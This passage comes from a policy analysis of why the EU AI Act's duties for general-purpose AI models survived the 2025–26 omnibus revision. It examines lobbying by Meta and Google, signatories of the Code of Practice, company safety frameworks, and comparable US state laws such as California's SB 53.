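Its members may still have objected to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can change it by delegated act, so there was little point in pressing Parliament and the Council to do so. The dates for labelling and high-risk systems could change only through the omnibus, and only if it became law before August. An association that could press for only a few changes would have put those dates first.

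### Meta's case for deletion

Meta wanted the EU to stop applying and enforcing the entire AI Act while it removed Chapter V and Recital 106, which concerns copyright. The Act would then go back to regulating how people use AI. Meta pointed out that lawmakers had added the chapter after the Commission had finished its impact assessment, with no official estimate of what it would cost.

Meta also listed four "systemic flaws":

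- The Act regulates the same risks twice, once for the developer of a model and again for the company that builds a product on it.
- It relies on arbitrary technical metrics that have nothing to do with risk.
- It depends on standardised methods that do not exist yet.
- Some of its obligations are infeasible in the present state of AI science.

Those who complain about duplication overlook how different the two sets of duties are. The Lyon firm with the recruitment tool can check whether its product ranks women below men, but it lacks the staff and access to find out whether the underlying model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

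Meta had a stronger case when it objected that testing methods were missing. No harmonised standard for testing these models existed, and Meta could cite the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, for the view that no single benchmark captures systemic risk. But the Code of Practice had been available for three months by then, and it does not rest on a single benchmark. Several of Meta's competitors had also signed the Code, committing themselves to do what Meta considered impossible. Meta answered that signatories shared its technical objections. Google's paper supports this for the compute threshold, but not for the rest of the chapter.

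Meta estimated the cost of the duties at millions of euros per model release and "tens of full-time technical staff", but gave no breakdown. Even if the estimate is right, that is a small sum for a company that trains models of this size. A fine of 3 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue, which was about $165 billion, would come to nearly $5 billion. Meta might therefore care more about when enforcement starts than about the yearly cost of compliance, and its later requests focused more on the timing of enforcement.

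Meta's demand for deletion is hard to reconcile with the idea that the duties were too light to fight. It better fits the lock-in explanation, which predicts that the developers who had prepared least would ask for most. Meta had refused to sign the Code, while Google had signed it and asked for much less. But this compares only two companies, and Meta's dislike of the rules may explain both its refusal to sign and its demand for deletion. Meta also had a particular reason to object, because it had built its AI strategy on releasing model weights for others to modify, and it argued that the duties penalised this approach.

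### The argument about compute

Much of Meta's submission concerns the threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta argued that nobody can measure training compute precisely, and noted that the Commission itself tolerates an error of 30 per cent. Meta is right, but the error rarely matters, because an estimate within that margin can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold only if its true compute lies between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

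Meta also warned that developers would need expensive systems to log computation in the hardware. The Commission's guidelines accept the much simpler formula based on parameters and training tokens, which any developer knows for its own models. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* also disagreed with Meta on this point, calling compute "readily trackable" because developers must record it anyway to work out their energy use. But it considered some of the counting unworkable, for example when only part of a synthetic dataset ends up in the final training run.

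The examples of efficient models do more damage to the threshold. One is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. By DeepSeek's published figures, the model underneath it has 37 billion active parameters and saw 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

or a third of the threshold, although R1 competed with leading American models when it came out.

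Meta's other example, s1 from Stanford University, is weaker. Its developers fine-tuned an existing model, so its low training cost excludes most of the work, which went into training that earlier model. The model is known for a technique that improves its answers by letting it compute for longer, yet Meta cited it as evidence that models can reason well with "much lower inference compute", meaning less computation when they answer.

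At most, these examples show that the threshold misses some capable models. The natural remedy is to include those models, and Article 51 already allows the Commission to designate them individually. Meta concluded instead that the EU should stop regulating models as such. It also imagined a huge model trained only for translation, which would exceed the threshold but pose little risk. But a model that performs only one task would probably not count as general-purpose.

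### The argument about other countries

Meta told the Commission that Europe was isolating itself. It named the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, China, Singapore and Switzerland as countries that had chosen to enable AI, and wrote that the EU's hope of setting a global standard had "proven to be misplaced".

Meta's list was selective. California, where Meta has its headquarters, had adopted SB 53 two weeks earlier. The list omitted South Korea, which had already passed a general AI law, and included China even though it had made labelling AI-generated content compulsory. Meta was right about the US federal government, which was trying to remove regulation.

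Meta's argument matters for the foreign-law version of lock-in, whether or not it was accurate. Meta, the most determined opponent of the duties, told the Commission that Europe stood alone, and the Commission kept the duties anyway. The Commission may not have believed Meta, or may not have cared much what other countries did.

Meta also overstated its support among governments. It cited calls from Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Poland and Czechia to simplify the AI rules, but of these only Czechia had clearly asked for a delay that covered the model duties. Meta cited Mario Draghi's September 2025 speech only in its chapter on high-risk systems. That was prudent, because Draghi had credited the Code with making the model rules clearer.

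### Requests for a higher threshold

Google wrote that the AI Act needed "not an overhaul, but targeted, strategic simplifications". It first proposed raising the compute threshold to 10^26 operations. It also suggested exploring a process for identifying models that perform as well as those above the new threshold but need less compute, for instance because their developer distilled them from a larger model.

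Raising the threshold would have released models such as Llama 3.1 from the systemic-risk duties, while the capability process would have brought other models in. Efficient Chinese models would have been obvious candidates, but the process could also have covered Google's own products, since Google distils smaller models from larger ones too. The proposal is therefore not clear evidence of a competitive motive. Google accepted that the most capable models should have extra duties but disputed which models those were.

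One of Google's reasons for proposing 10^26 was that it would "align with international discussions", and California's SB 53 uses the same figure. If foreign laws had helped to keep the duties in place, we would expect developers to ask for this kind of alignment rather than for deletion. But Erben and colleagues had recommended 10^26 to the Commission months earlier without relying on California, so Google may have adopted a number already circulating in Brussels.

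*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, whose author is unknown, asked the Commission to raise the compute threshold before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It also asked that developers be allowed to choose to be judged on capabilities instead of compute. Most of its other requests concern compliance details, such as whether a developer must update its documentation after every small change to a model.

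One request dealt with companies that modify somebody else's model. The Commission was considering an approach that could add the compute used for the modification to the compute used for the original model. If a developer trained a model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations and a customer fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^23, the total would be just over the 10^25 threshold, and the customer would become responsible for a systemic-risk model after contributing 2 per cent of the computation. The objection was that the customer might not know the original figure. The rule could also discourage small safety improvements to a model already close to the threshold.

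Another request was to loosen the test for "safely derived models" in a draft of the Code. The draft allowed a developer to skip parts of the safety process for a modified version of a model that had already been through it, provided the new version scored no higher on any leading benchmark of general ability. Under the requested change, the new version would have to meet that condition in only a majority of the relevant benchmark categories.

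Someone who asks when to update a form expects to have to fill it in, so the paper is some evidence that at least one organisation was planning for the duties before they applied. It is not evidence that the organisation had already spent money on them.

The Commission granted few of these requests. The threshold stayed at 10^25, and the final guidelines still count the compute used for non-public synthetic data. The request for a grace period for signatories was more successful, since the AI Office promised to treat them as acting in good faith during the first year.

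### From deletion to delay

After the Commission published a proposal that left the model duties unchanged, Meta stopped asking for the removal of Chapter V. In its December amendments, it instead asked lawmakers to "stop the clock" for the whole Act, with an explicit grace period for general-purpose models in Article 113. It also asked them to align Article 101, which sets out the fines for model developers, with a pause until 2 August 2028.

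Parliament and the Council did not add this delay, although Meta had proposed it in a paper that identified the articles to amend. Meta sent the proposal to at least one national government three months before Parliament voted.

On 11 March 2026, Meta returned to its broader criticism in a 44-page response to the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of EU digital law. Meta called the model rules "a major and misguided departure" from the Act's original logic and asked the EU to "reconsider" the chapter containing them. It considered the omnibus inadequate, repeated its request for a comprehensive pause, and insisted that the review cover the AI Act. Parliament's committees adopted their amendments a week later without any relief for model developers, so Meta was probably already looking beyond the omnibus to the next opportunity to change the rules.

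The response also describes products that Meta had delayed, limited or withdrawn in Europe. Meta's AI assistant arrived almost 18 months late, and its smart glasses got their chatbot a year late. But the assistant reached Europe in March 2025, before the model duties applied. Meta blamed that delay on general regulatory uncertainty, and several of its other examples on specific privacy, competition or advertising rules. The model duties may have worried Meta more as a future risk than as a cause of past problems.

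### Whether anyone defended the duties

No company or trade association in the table defended the duties, or told the Commission that it had already paid to comply and wanted the rules left unchanged.

The closest example of increasing returns, where meeting one requirement makes the next one cheaper, is a small one. It is the remark that compute is easy to track because the Act makes developers record it for other purposes. But the phrase "will already need to" describes a cost that developers expected, not one they had paid. Meta, by contrast, wrote at length in its submission about systems that developers would still have to build.

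Companies also use position papers to support rules that help them, so the lack of any defence carries some weight. In December Meta asked lawmakers to keep two of the Commission's changes: the permission to use sensitive data to correct bias and the AI Office's role as central supervisor. It also wanted the AI Office's authority to extend to large platforms' internal AI tools. According to Lobbyregister's *Umsetzungsgesetze zum europäischen AI Act* (2026), Amazon also favoured centralised supervision when Germany was preparing its national law.

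The table omits several important developers. None of the signed papers comes from Mistral, OpenAI or Anthropic, though Mistral had signed the July 2025 letter asking for a clock-stop. Any of them may have defended the duties elsewhere. In Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), Microsoft's German subsidiary lists its general aims as a risk-based approach and a sensible division of responsibilities, which are compatible with either supporting or opposing Article 55.

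### Which requests succeeded

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, compared the Digital Omnibus with the lobbying of large technology companies and concluded that those companies had shaped it. That is plausible for much of the package. But such a comparison finds successful requests more easily than failed ones, and the failed ones are more informative when it comes to the duties for general-purpose models.

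Google made five recommendations on the AI Act. Lawmakers gave it at least part of what it wanted on three of them:

- It asked for permission to use sensitive data to correct bias in all systems and models, and got it under stricter conditions.
- It asked that the labelling duty start at least six months after the labelling code was finished. Lawmakers gave older systems four extra months.
- It asked for earlier and narrower guidelines on high-risk systems, or a deferral. Lawmakers postponed the duties themselves by at least a year.

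Its other two recommendations concerned general-purpose models, and both failed. One was the higher threshold, and the other was to limit the copyright duty to acts covered by EU copyright law, so that a developer training a model in Texas, for example, would not have to follow European copyright rules.

Meta's requests had similar results. It got a delay for high-risk systems, a single supervisor for many of its own products and the permission on bias. It did not get the pause for model developers or the deletion of the copyright rules. The copyright duty, which has no counterpart in California's SB 53, therefore survived opposition from two of the world's largest AI developers.

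A lack of influence also does not easily explain the outcome. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reports an earlier count by the same two campaign groups, which found that the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying had risen by 55.6 per cent in four years, from €97 million in 2021 to about €151 million. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. That money covered lobbying on every digital law, so it does not measure how hard Meta fought Chapter V. But Meta also made the most far-reaching demand on the model duties, and that demand failed while several of Meta's other requests succeeded.

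None of the other authors in the table joined Meta in asking for deletion, which again suggests that it had too few allies.

### What written demands cannot reveal

When Meta asked for deletion in October, it may have wanted that outcome, or it may have asked for more than it expected to get so that a delay would look moderate. Its December paper is consistent with either explanation.

Documents that do not mention the duties for general-purpose models are even harder to interpret. KIBV, a German association of AI companies, organised its March 2026 paper as an assessment of each amendment in the Commission's proposal, so the paper had no obvious place for Articles 51 to 55, which the Commission had not proposed to amend (KIBV, 2026). Amazon's register entry concerned German legislation, which could not have changed duties that the Commission enforces. A developer that wanted the duties repealed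 could also leave the argument to Meta, which was already making it and being criticised for it.

Developers also have reasons not to mention compliance they have already paid for. A company that told the Commission the duties cost it little would weaken its case on every other rule and might invite stricter ones. The lack of such statements is therefore only moderate evidence against lock-in.

*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on interviews with companies that work with high-risk systems or general-purpose AI. It reports their answers anonymously, so the companies may have been franker. It concludes that the AI Act "itself is not the main obstacle". The companies struggled most with the Act's overlap with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services. These overlaps mainly affect firms that put AI into products,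 and they give those firms little reason to spend effort on Article 55.

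## What developers had built by the time the law was reopened

Lobbying papers record what companies wanted from the EU, but not how much they had already done to comply. Sunk costs could have protected the model duties only if developers had done most of that work before the Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that Anthropic also signed.

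xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said on 31 July that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, Outlook Business (2025) reports.

Meta had refused to sign the Code on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

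These positions had barely changed a year later. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter. At least one small company, Accexible, had dropped off since an earlier Commission list, but all the large developers that signed in 2025 remained. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, the two model developers that had signed the July 2025 letter asking for a clock-stop, were also still listed.

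Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing. Meta was not refusing EU codes on principle, since it accepted the EU code on labelling AI-generated content in the summer of 2026, according to *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026).

Most of the 21 signatories matter little for the systemic-risk duties. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

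A company's signature is weak evidence that it had invested in compliance. Companies expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines in return for signing, and the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reports. A company that signed for these reasons had promised to do the work but may not have started it.

However, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. Companies that take part learn how the regulator and their competitors interpret unclear requirements. This resembles one of Arthur's conditions for increasing returns, the gain from doing what others do, but in November 2025 the taskforce was too new to have made the duties much harder to change.

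### What the safety frameworks already covered

Several developers had written safety frameworks before the Code existed. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and a company first tried it that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by December 2025.

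METR looked for nine elements in these frameworks, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting a launch. Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI covered all nine, and xAI covered six. Mistral, which signed the whole Code, was not among the twelve companies.

The table compares METR's findings, and some of OpenAI's practices, with the Code's safety chapter.

| Item | What developers already had | What the Code added |
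|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks | Measurable tiers for four named risks, and a forecast of when the company's models will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Evaluations | A timetable for testing in nine; a promise to draw out a model's full abilities in seven | A full assessment before launch, lighter tests at set points, and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
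| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse in all twelve; protection of model parameters in eleven | Safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, and security against specified kinds of intruder |
| Outside assessment | Plans for some kind of oversight in all twelve | Independent evaluators before launch, with exceptions, and free access for evaluators afterwards |
| Incident reports | Not one of METR's nine elements | A first report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days |
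| Reports to the AI Office | None; OpenAI published "system cards" describing its tests of major models | The full framework and a report on each model |

The overlap is greatest for risk tiers. OpenAI has had a general safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, since 2023. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU's Code and California's law. Its middle tier for these weapons has almost the same wording, including the comparison with 2021.

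OpenAI had no such definition to reuse for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories must assess. It calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers, and argues that monitoring a model after release works better than testing it beforehand. The Code requires tiers for all four risks and allows other criteria only for risks outside that list, so OpenAI's published text would not satisfy the Code on this point. But that text summarizes a fuller framework meant for the AI Office, and the fuller version may contain the tiers.

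Security was probably one of the more expensive items. Signatories must protect their most capable models against threats that include a group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The European Commission gave these security measures as its example when it acknowledged that signatories might need time to carry out the whole Code. Eleven of the twelve frameworks already promised to protect model parameters, but that does not mean the protection was in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments which found that companies had done worst on this kind of security.

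The Code made a bigger change to outside assessment. OpenAI writes that it "may" ask independent experts for help, whereas the Code requires signatories to use independent evaluators before launch unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. After launch, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days.

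Most developers' published policies had not previously included the incident deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The forms take little work, but a company can meet the two-day deadline only if it already has staff watching for incidents and records of what the model did.

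Model reports also go beyond an ordinary system card. The developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep such plans private and would be unlikely to report them voluntarily.

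In a separate assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, which suggests that much was missing. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

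These scores do not measure compliance with the Code, because the criteria came from elsewhere. The researchers graded written commitments, and a company may do more than it writes down. But the Code has requirements in both areas where the companies were weak, so a signatory that kept its promises had substantial work to do.

### Evidence of investment

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is clear evidence that the company changed its documents and organisation partly for the EU. It makes OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code and gives the subsidiary's board oversight of systemic risks. It also provides for a review of the framework at least every 12 months and a decision every six months on whether to update the reports on OpenAI's most capable models.

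But OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May 2026, six months after the Commission's proposal and three weeks after negotiators had agreed on the final text. The published document therefore cannot have influenced either.

The private version may be older. The Code requires a signatory to complete its framework at least two weeks before placing a systemic-risk model on the market, and to give it to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. A signatory that launched such a model in the autumn of 2025 should therefore have had a framework by then. However, the AI Office had promised to be patient with signatories during the first year, so some may have missed the deadline.

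OpenAI also stressed that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies parts of it to specific legal duties. If the EU repealed Article 55, OpenAI could stop sending model reports to the AI Office and end its Irish board's special role. It would probably keep most of the testing, which it was already doing, and California's law would still require it to publish a framework.

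Companies without a framework could adapt a sample that METR (2025) published in August 2025, based on the Code's safety chapter and existing company policies. The sample made a framework easier to write, but it did not make models easier to test or secure. A company could therefore produce a plausible framework without having invested much.

Spending is harder to trace than documents because the Code does not require companies to disclose their compliance costs. They send full model reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Meta, which estimated the cost at millions of euros per model release, opposed the duties and had not signed the Code. The Future Society's percentages were a forecast from 2023. Neither figure measures what a signatory spent, so neither can show that sunk costs protected the duties.

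### Whether the Code followed the companies

The dates suggest that the Code followed existing practice at the leading companies. METR already had three company policies to compare in August 2024, three months before the Code's drafters issued their first draft. In February 2025, five months before the final Code, OpenAI (2025) described a rule that it would continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, not "critical".

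The Code's drafters borrowed from these practices. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a "model specification", a document describing how a developer intends its model to behave, and signatories must now include one in their model reports. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from a research centre on AI governance, concludes that the Code "formalizes this practice". OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) likewise describes the Code as building on work the company had already advanced. OpenAI has an interest in appearing to have been ahead of the law, but its earlier policies support the claim for risk tiers and testing before release.

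For other companies, the order is less clear. More than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, while experts were drafting the Code or after they had finished. The promises made in Seoul could alone explain many of these frameworks. But a company writing one in spring 2025 could also have read drafts of the Code and prepared to meet both the Seoul promises and the Code.

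Developers also had a chance to shape the Code in their favour. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that large companies had privileged access to the drafting. The Commission had openly planned separate workshops between model developers and the drafters, reasoning that the Code was mainly addressed to those developers. The chairs of the safety chapter wrote that they had used several rounds of feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and had made "difficult trade-offs".

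The two accounts are compatible, because drafters can consult everyone and still listen most to the companies that know how the models work. The final chapter lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that compliance still depends partly on developers' own criteria, including what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. A developer can lower its compliance costs by choosing lenient criteria, which supports the explanation that the duties were too light to be worth fighting.

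But large companies would hardly have volunteered to report incidents within two days, give evaluators access to a model without its usual safeguards, or report their plans for the next six months. The Code took much of its structure from the leading developers and added supervision. Those developers could already do much of the technical work, so repeal would have saved them something, mainly by removing the supervision, but less than the full cost of the duties.

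### Meta's framework

Meta's case is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that developers with their own frameworks had little to gain from repeal. It published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign the Code and eight months before it asked the Commission to delete the chapter on general-purpose models. In the passage METR quotes, Meta promises that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk.

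Companies with more complete frameworks did not consistently ask for less relief from the rules. By METR's count, Meta's framework was as complete as Google DeepMind's, but Google signed the Code and asked only for a higher compute threshold. xAI had a less complete framework than Meta and still signed the safety chapter. METR listed no framework for Mistral, which asked for a pause and then signed the whole Code.

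Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, so its dislike of the copyright rules cannot explain why it refused that chapter. It must have objected to the chapter itself or to the idea of submitting to it.

Part of the explanation may be that Meta's framework covered less. It dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, while the Code also requires developers to assess loss of control, harmful manipulation, and radiological and nuclear risks. Meta also based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, whereas the Code defines its tiers by what the model can do. Under Meta's test, a model might stay below the threshold if a competitor's model could already help an attacker just as much.

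Meta's practice of publishing model parameters is another likely reason. Under the Code, a company should restrict or withdraw a model when its risks become unacceptable, but it cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. Safeguards should also withstand attempts to remove them by further training, which is difficult to ensure when anyone can train the model. But open release also removes some obligations, because the Code's security requirements end once the parameters are public.

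Meta's own framework also let it decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and let it rewrite the threshold. Under Article 55, the AI Office could question those decisions and eventually fine Meta, whether or not the company signed the Code. In the formula for a developer's incentive to seek repeal, the cost of the duties, c, must therefore include lost freedom as well as staff and testing. A developer can do most of the technical work voluntarily and still value repeal highly.

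This considerably weakens the sunk-cost explanation. Having a framework already may have made some companies more willing to accept the duties, but Meta had one and still made the most far-reaching demand in the lobbying papers. If prior investment helped the duties survive, it probably did so by leaving Meta with few allies rather than by removing every developer's motive to seek repeal.

### How easily developers loosened their frameworks

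Voluntary frameworks protect the law only if developers would keep them without it, and OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests they might not. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, saying it would handle the problem through other policies. The Code, published that July, made harmful manipulation one of its four mandatory risks, and OpenAI's document of May 2026 includes manipulation again, though without tiers.

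OpenAI dropped part of its voluntary practice, then restored some of it in a document written for legal duties. The EU's rules required something the company had recently decided to leave out of its main safety policy. But the extra work was apparently small, since OpenAI still has no finished method for assessing this risk before release.

Stelling and colleagues found other cases up to December 2025 in which companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They could not always tell whether a company had learned something or had lowered its standard, because many revisions had no record of changes. Several companies also judged risk by comparison with their competitors. If one company relaxes its safeguards, the others can relax theirs and still claim to follow their frameworks.

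The Code makes it harder for a company to lower its standards unnoticed, though it does not prevent the company from lowering them. A signatory must record every change to its framework, explain the reason and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the reasons for them, within 30 days.

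Developers may also have more reason to seek repeal if they can easily revise their practices. If a developer can cut its testing whenever a competitor does, the cost it would bear without the duties, s, may be much lower in a year than it is today. A developer that expects to follow its competitors in cutting tests would therefore gain more from repeal than its current practices suggest.

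## Foreign laws and the order in which they came

A developer cannot change a California statute the way it can change its own safety framework. State laws could therefore have reduced what developers stood to gain from repeal in the EU, but only if those laws existed, or at least looked likely, when the EU made its decisions.

Three US states have passed laws of this kind: California (SB 53), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The federal government has no such statute. Its nearest equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

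### The European and American dates

| Date | Event | State laws signed by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | 0 |
| 4 July 2025 | European Commission refuses to pause the AI Act | 0 |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | 1 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus, leaving the model duties alone | 1 |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | 1 |
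| 19 December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | 2 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | 2 |
| 26 March 2026 | European Parliament adopts its amendments | 2 |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council negotiators reach a deal | 2 |
| 27 May 2026 | Illinois House passes SB 315 | 2 |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament and Council adopt the AI Omnibus | 2 |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | 3 |
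| 27 July 2026 | AI Omnibus enters into force | 3 |
| 29 September 2026 | Companies sign the federal accord | 3 |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act and SB 315 due to take effect | 3 |

These laws cannot explain why the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025, because no governor had signed one by then. Officials in Brussels had little reason to be confident that such laws would come, though they might have expected them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the previous September. Congress was also considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws until the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against it on 1 July.

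SB 53 was still unfinished in early July, and the duties in it that resemble the EU's were probably not settled. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates the state Senate's approval to 28 May and the Assembly's to 12 September. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill ultimately aimed to carry out the recommendations of an expert group that reported in June, after the Senate had voted.

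By 19 November, SB 53 had been law for seven weeks but would not take effect for another six. The Commission's call for evidence on the omnibus had closed two weeks after Newsom signed it. SB 53 might have reassured a few officials, but it was a single state's law and came late in the drafting.

The foreign-law explanation is most plausible for the spring of 2026, when SB 53 was in force and New York had signed the RAISE Act. The Commission had also left the model duties out of its proposal, so foreign laws needed only to discourage amendments. Yet Meta, a Californian company, asked for a pause in December 2025 and again in March 2026. The second request came ten weeks after SB 53 took effect, so a similar law at home had not ended Meta's interest in relief from the European one.

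Illinois's SB 315 came too late to influence the EU deal. The Illinois House's unanimous vote, reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026), took place 20 days after the EU's negotiators had reached their agreement. The federal accord came two months after the omnibus entered into force.

The EU kept the model duties when no state had signed a comparable law, when one had, and when two had. This suggests that the laws made little difference, but it doesn't prove it, because the duties may have survived for different reasons at different stages. In July 2025, for example, they may have survived because time was short.

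Timing alone does not rule out every foreign law. South Korea had passed its general AI law before July 2025, but the Commission did not cite it either when explaining the omnibus.

### How closely the American laws match the EU's

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. A developer must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Each has a counterpart in Article 55 or the Code of Practice, but the EU also requires state-of-the-art evaluations and lets the AI Office test models itself. The California State Assembly's analysis describes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. California's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

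New York's RAISE Act most closely resembles Article 55's duty to report serious incidents. It gives developers 72 hours to report, while California allows 15 days and the EU's Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. According to Andrews, the RAISE Act covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Article 55 has no revenue test, so it could apply to a young company with a very large model and little revenue that would be exempt from the RAISE Act.

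Illinois added annual audits by an independent third party, which resemble the Code's requirement for outside evaluators. But according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, while the Code's evaluators test the model before launch. Developers do not need an auditor until 1 January 2028.

The EU and Illinois penalties differ much more than the duties do. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the Illinois maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum fine for Meta, nearly $5 billion, is about 5,000 times the Illinois figure for a first violation. A developer that objects to the AI Office's power to fine it would therefore have almost as much reason to seek repeal of the EU rule even if Illinois had a similar one.

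The federal accord is closer to the Code because both are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Unlike the Code, which is backed by Article 55, the accord is not backed by a federal statute.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 had already set up a voluntary federal review, in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, was still asking Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. Until the government published it, outsiders could not tell how much of the review work overlapped with the EU's duties.

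### What the overlap is worth to a developer

In the earlier example, a developer that would do none of the €10 million of work without the EU's law could expect to gain €1 million from lobbying for repeal. Suppose California now requires €3 million worth of the same work. With the other figures unchanged, the gain becomes

0.2 × (10 − 3) − 1 = 0.4

or €400,000. Lobbying still pays, and it would do so until state laws covered half the cost of the EU's duties. Laws that rely mainly on disclosure may well fall short of that, since they leave out much of the expensive testing.

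A developer that already had a safety framework, however, was doing most of what California requires anyway, so the state law hardly raises the amount it would spend without the EU. But the law keeps that amount from falling, because the developer can no longer drop its framework or stop reporting when competitors do. State laws may therefore have made developers' existing practices more durable, which would strengthen the sunk-cost explanation more than it would provide a separate one.

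### Whether the state laws depend on the EU's

If the EU repealed Article 55, the three state laws would remain in force, and their origins suggest that they would keep their political support. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the California law mirrors the bill then awaiting signature in New York.

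New York then brought its RAISE Act closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise used much of the Californian text but kept several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

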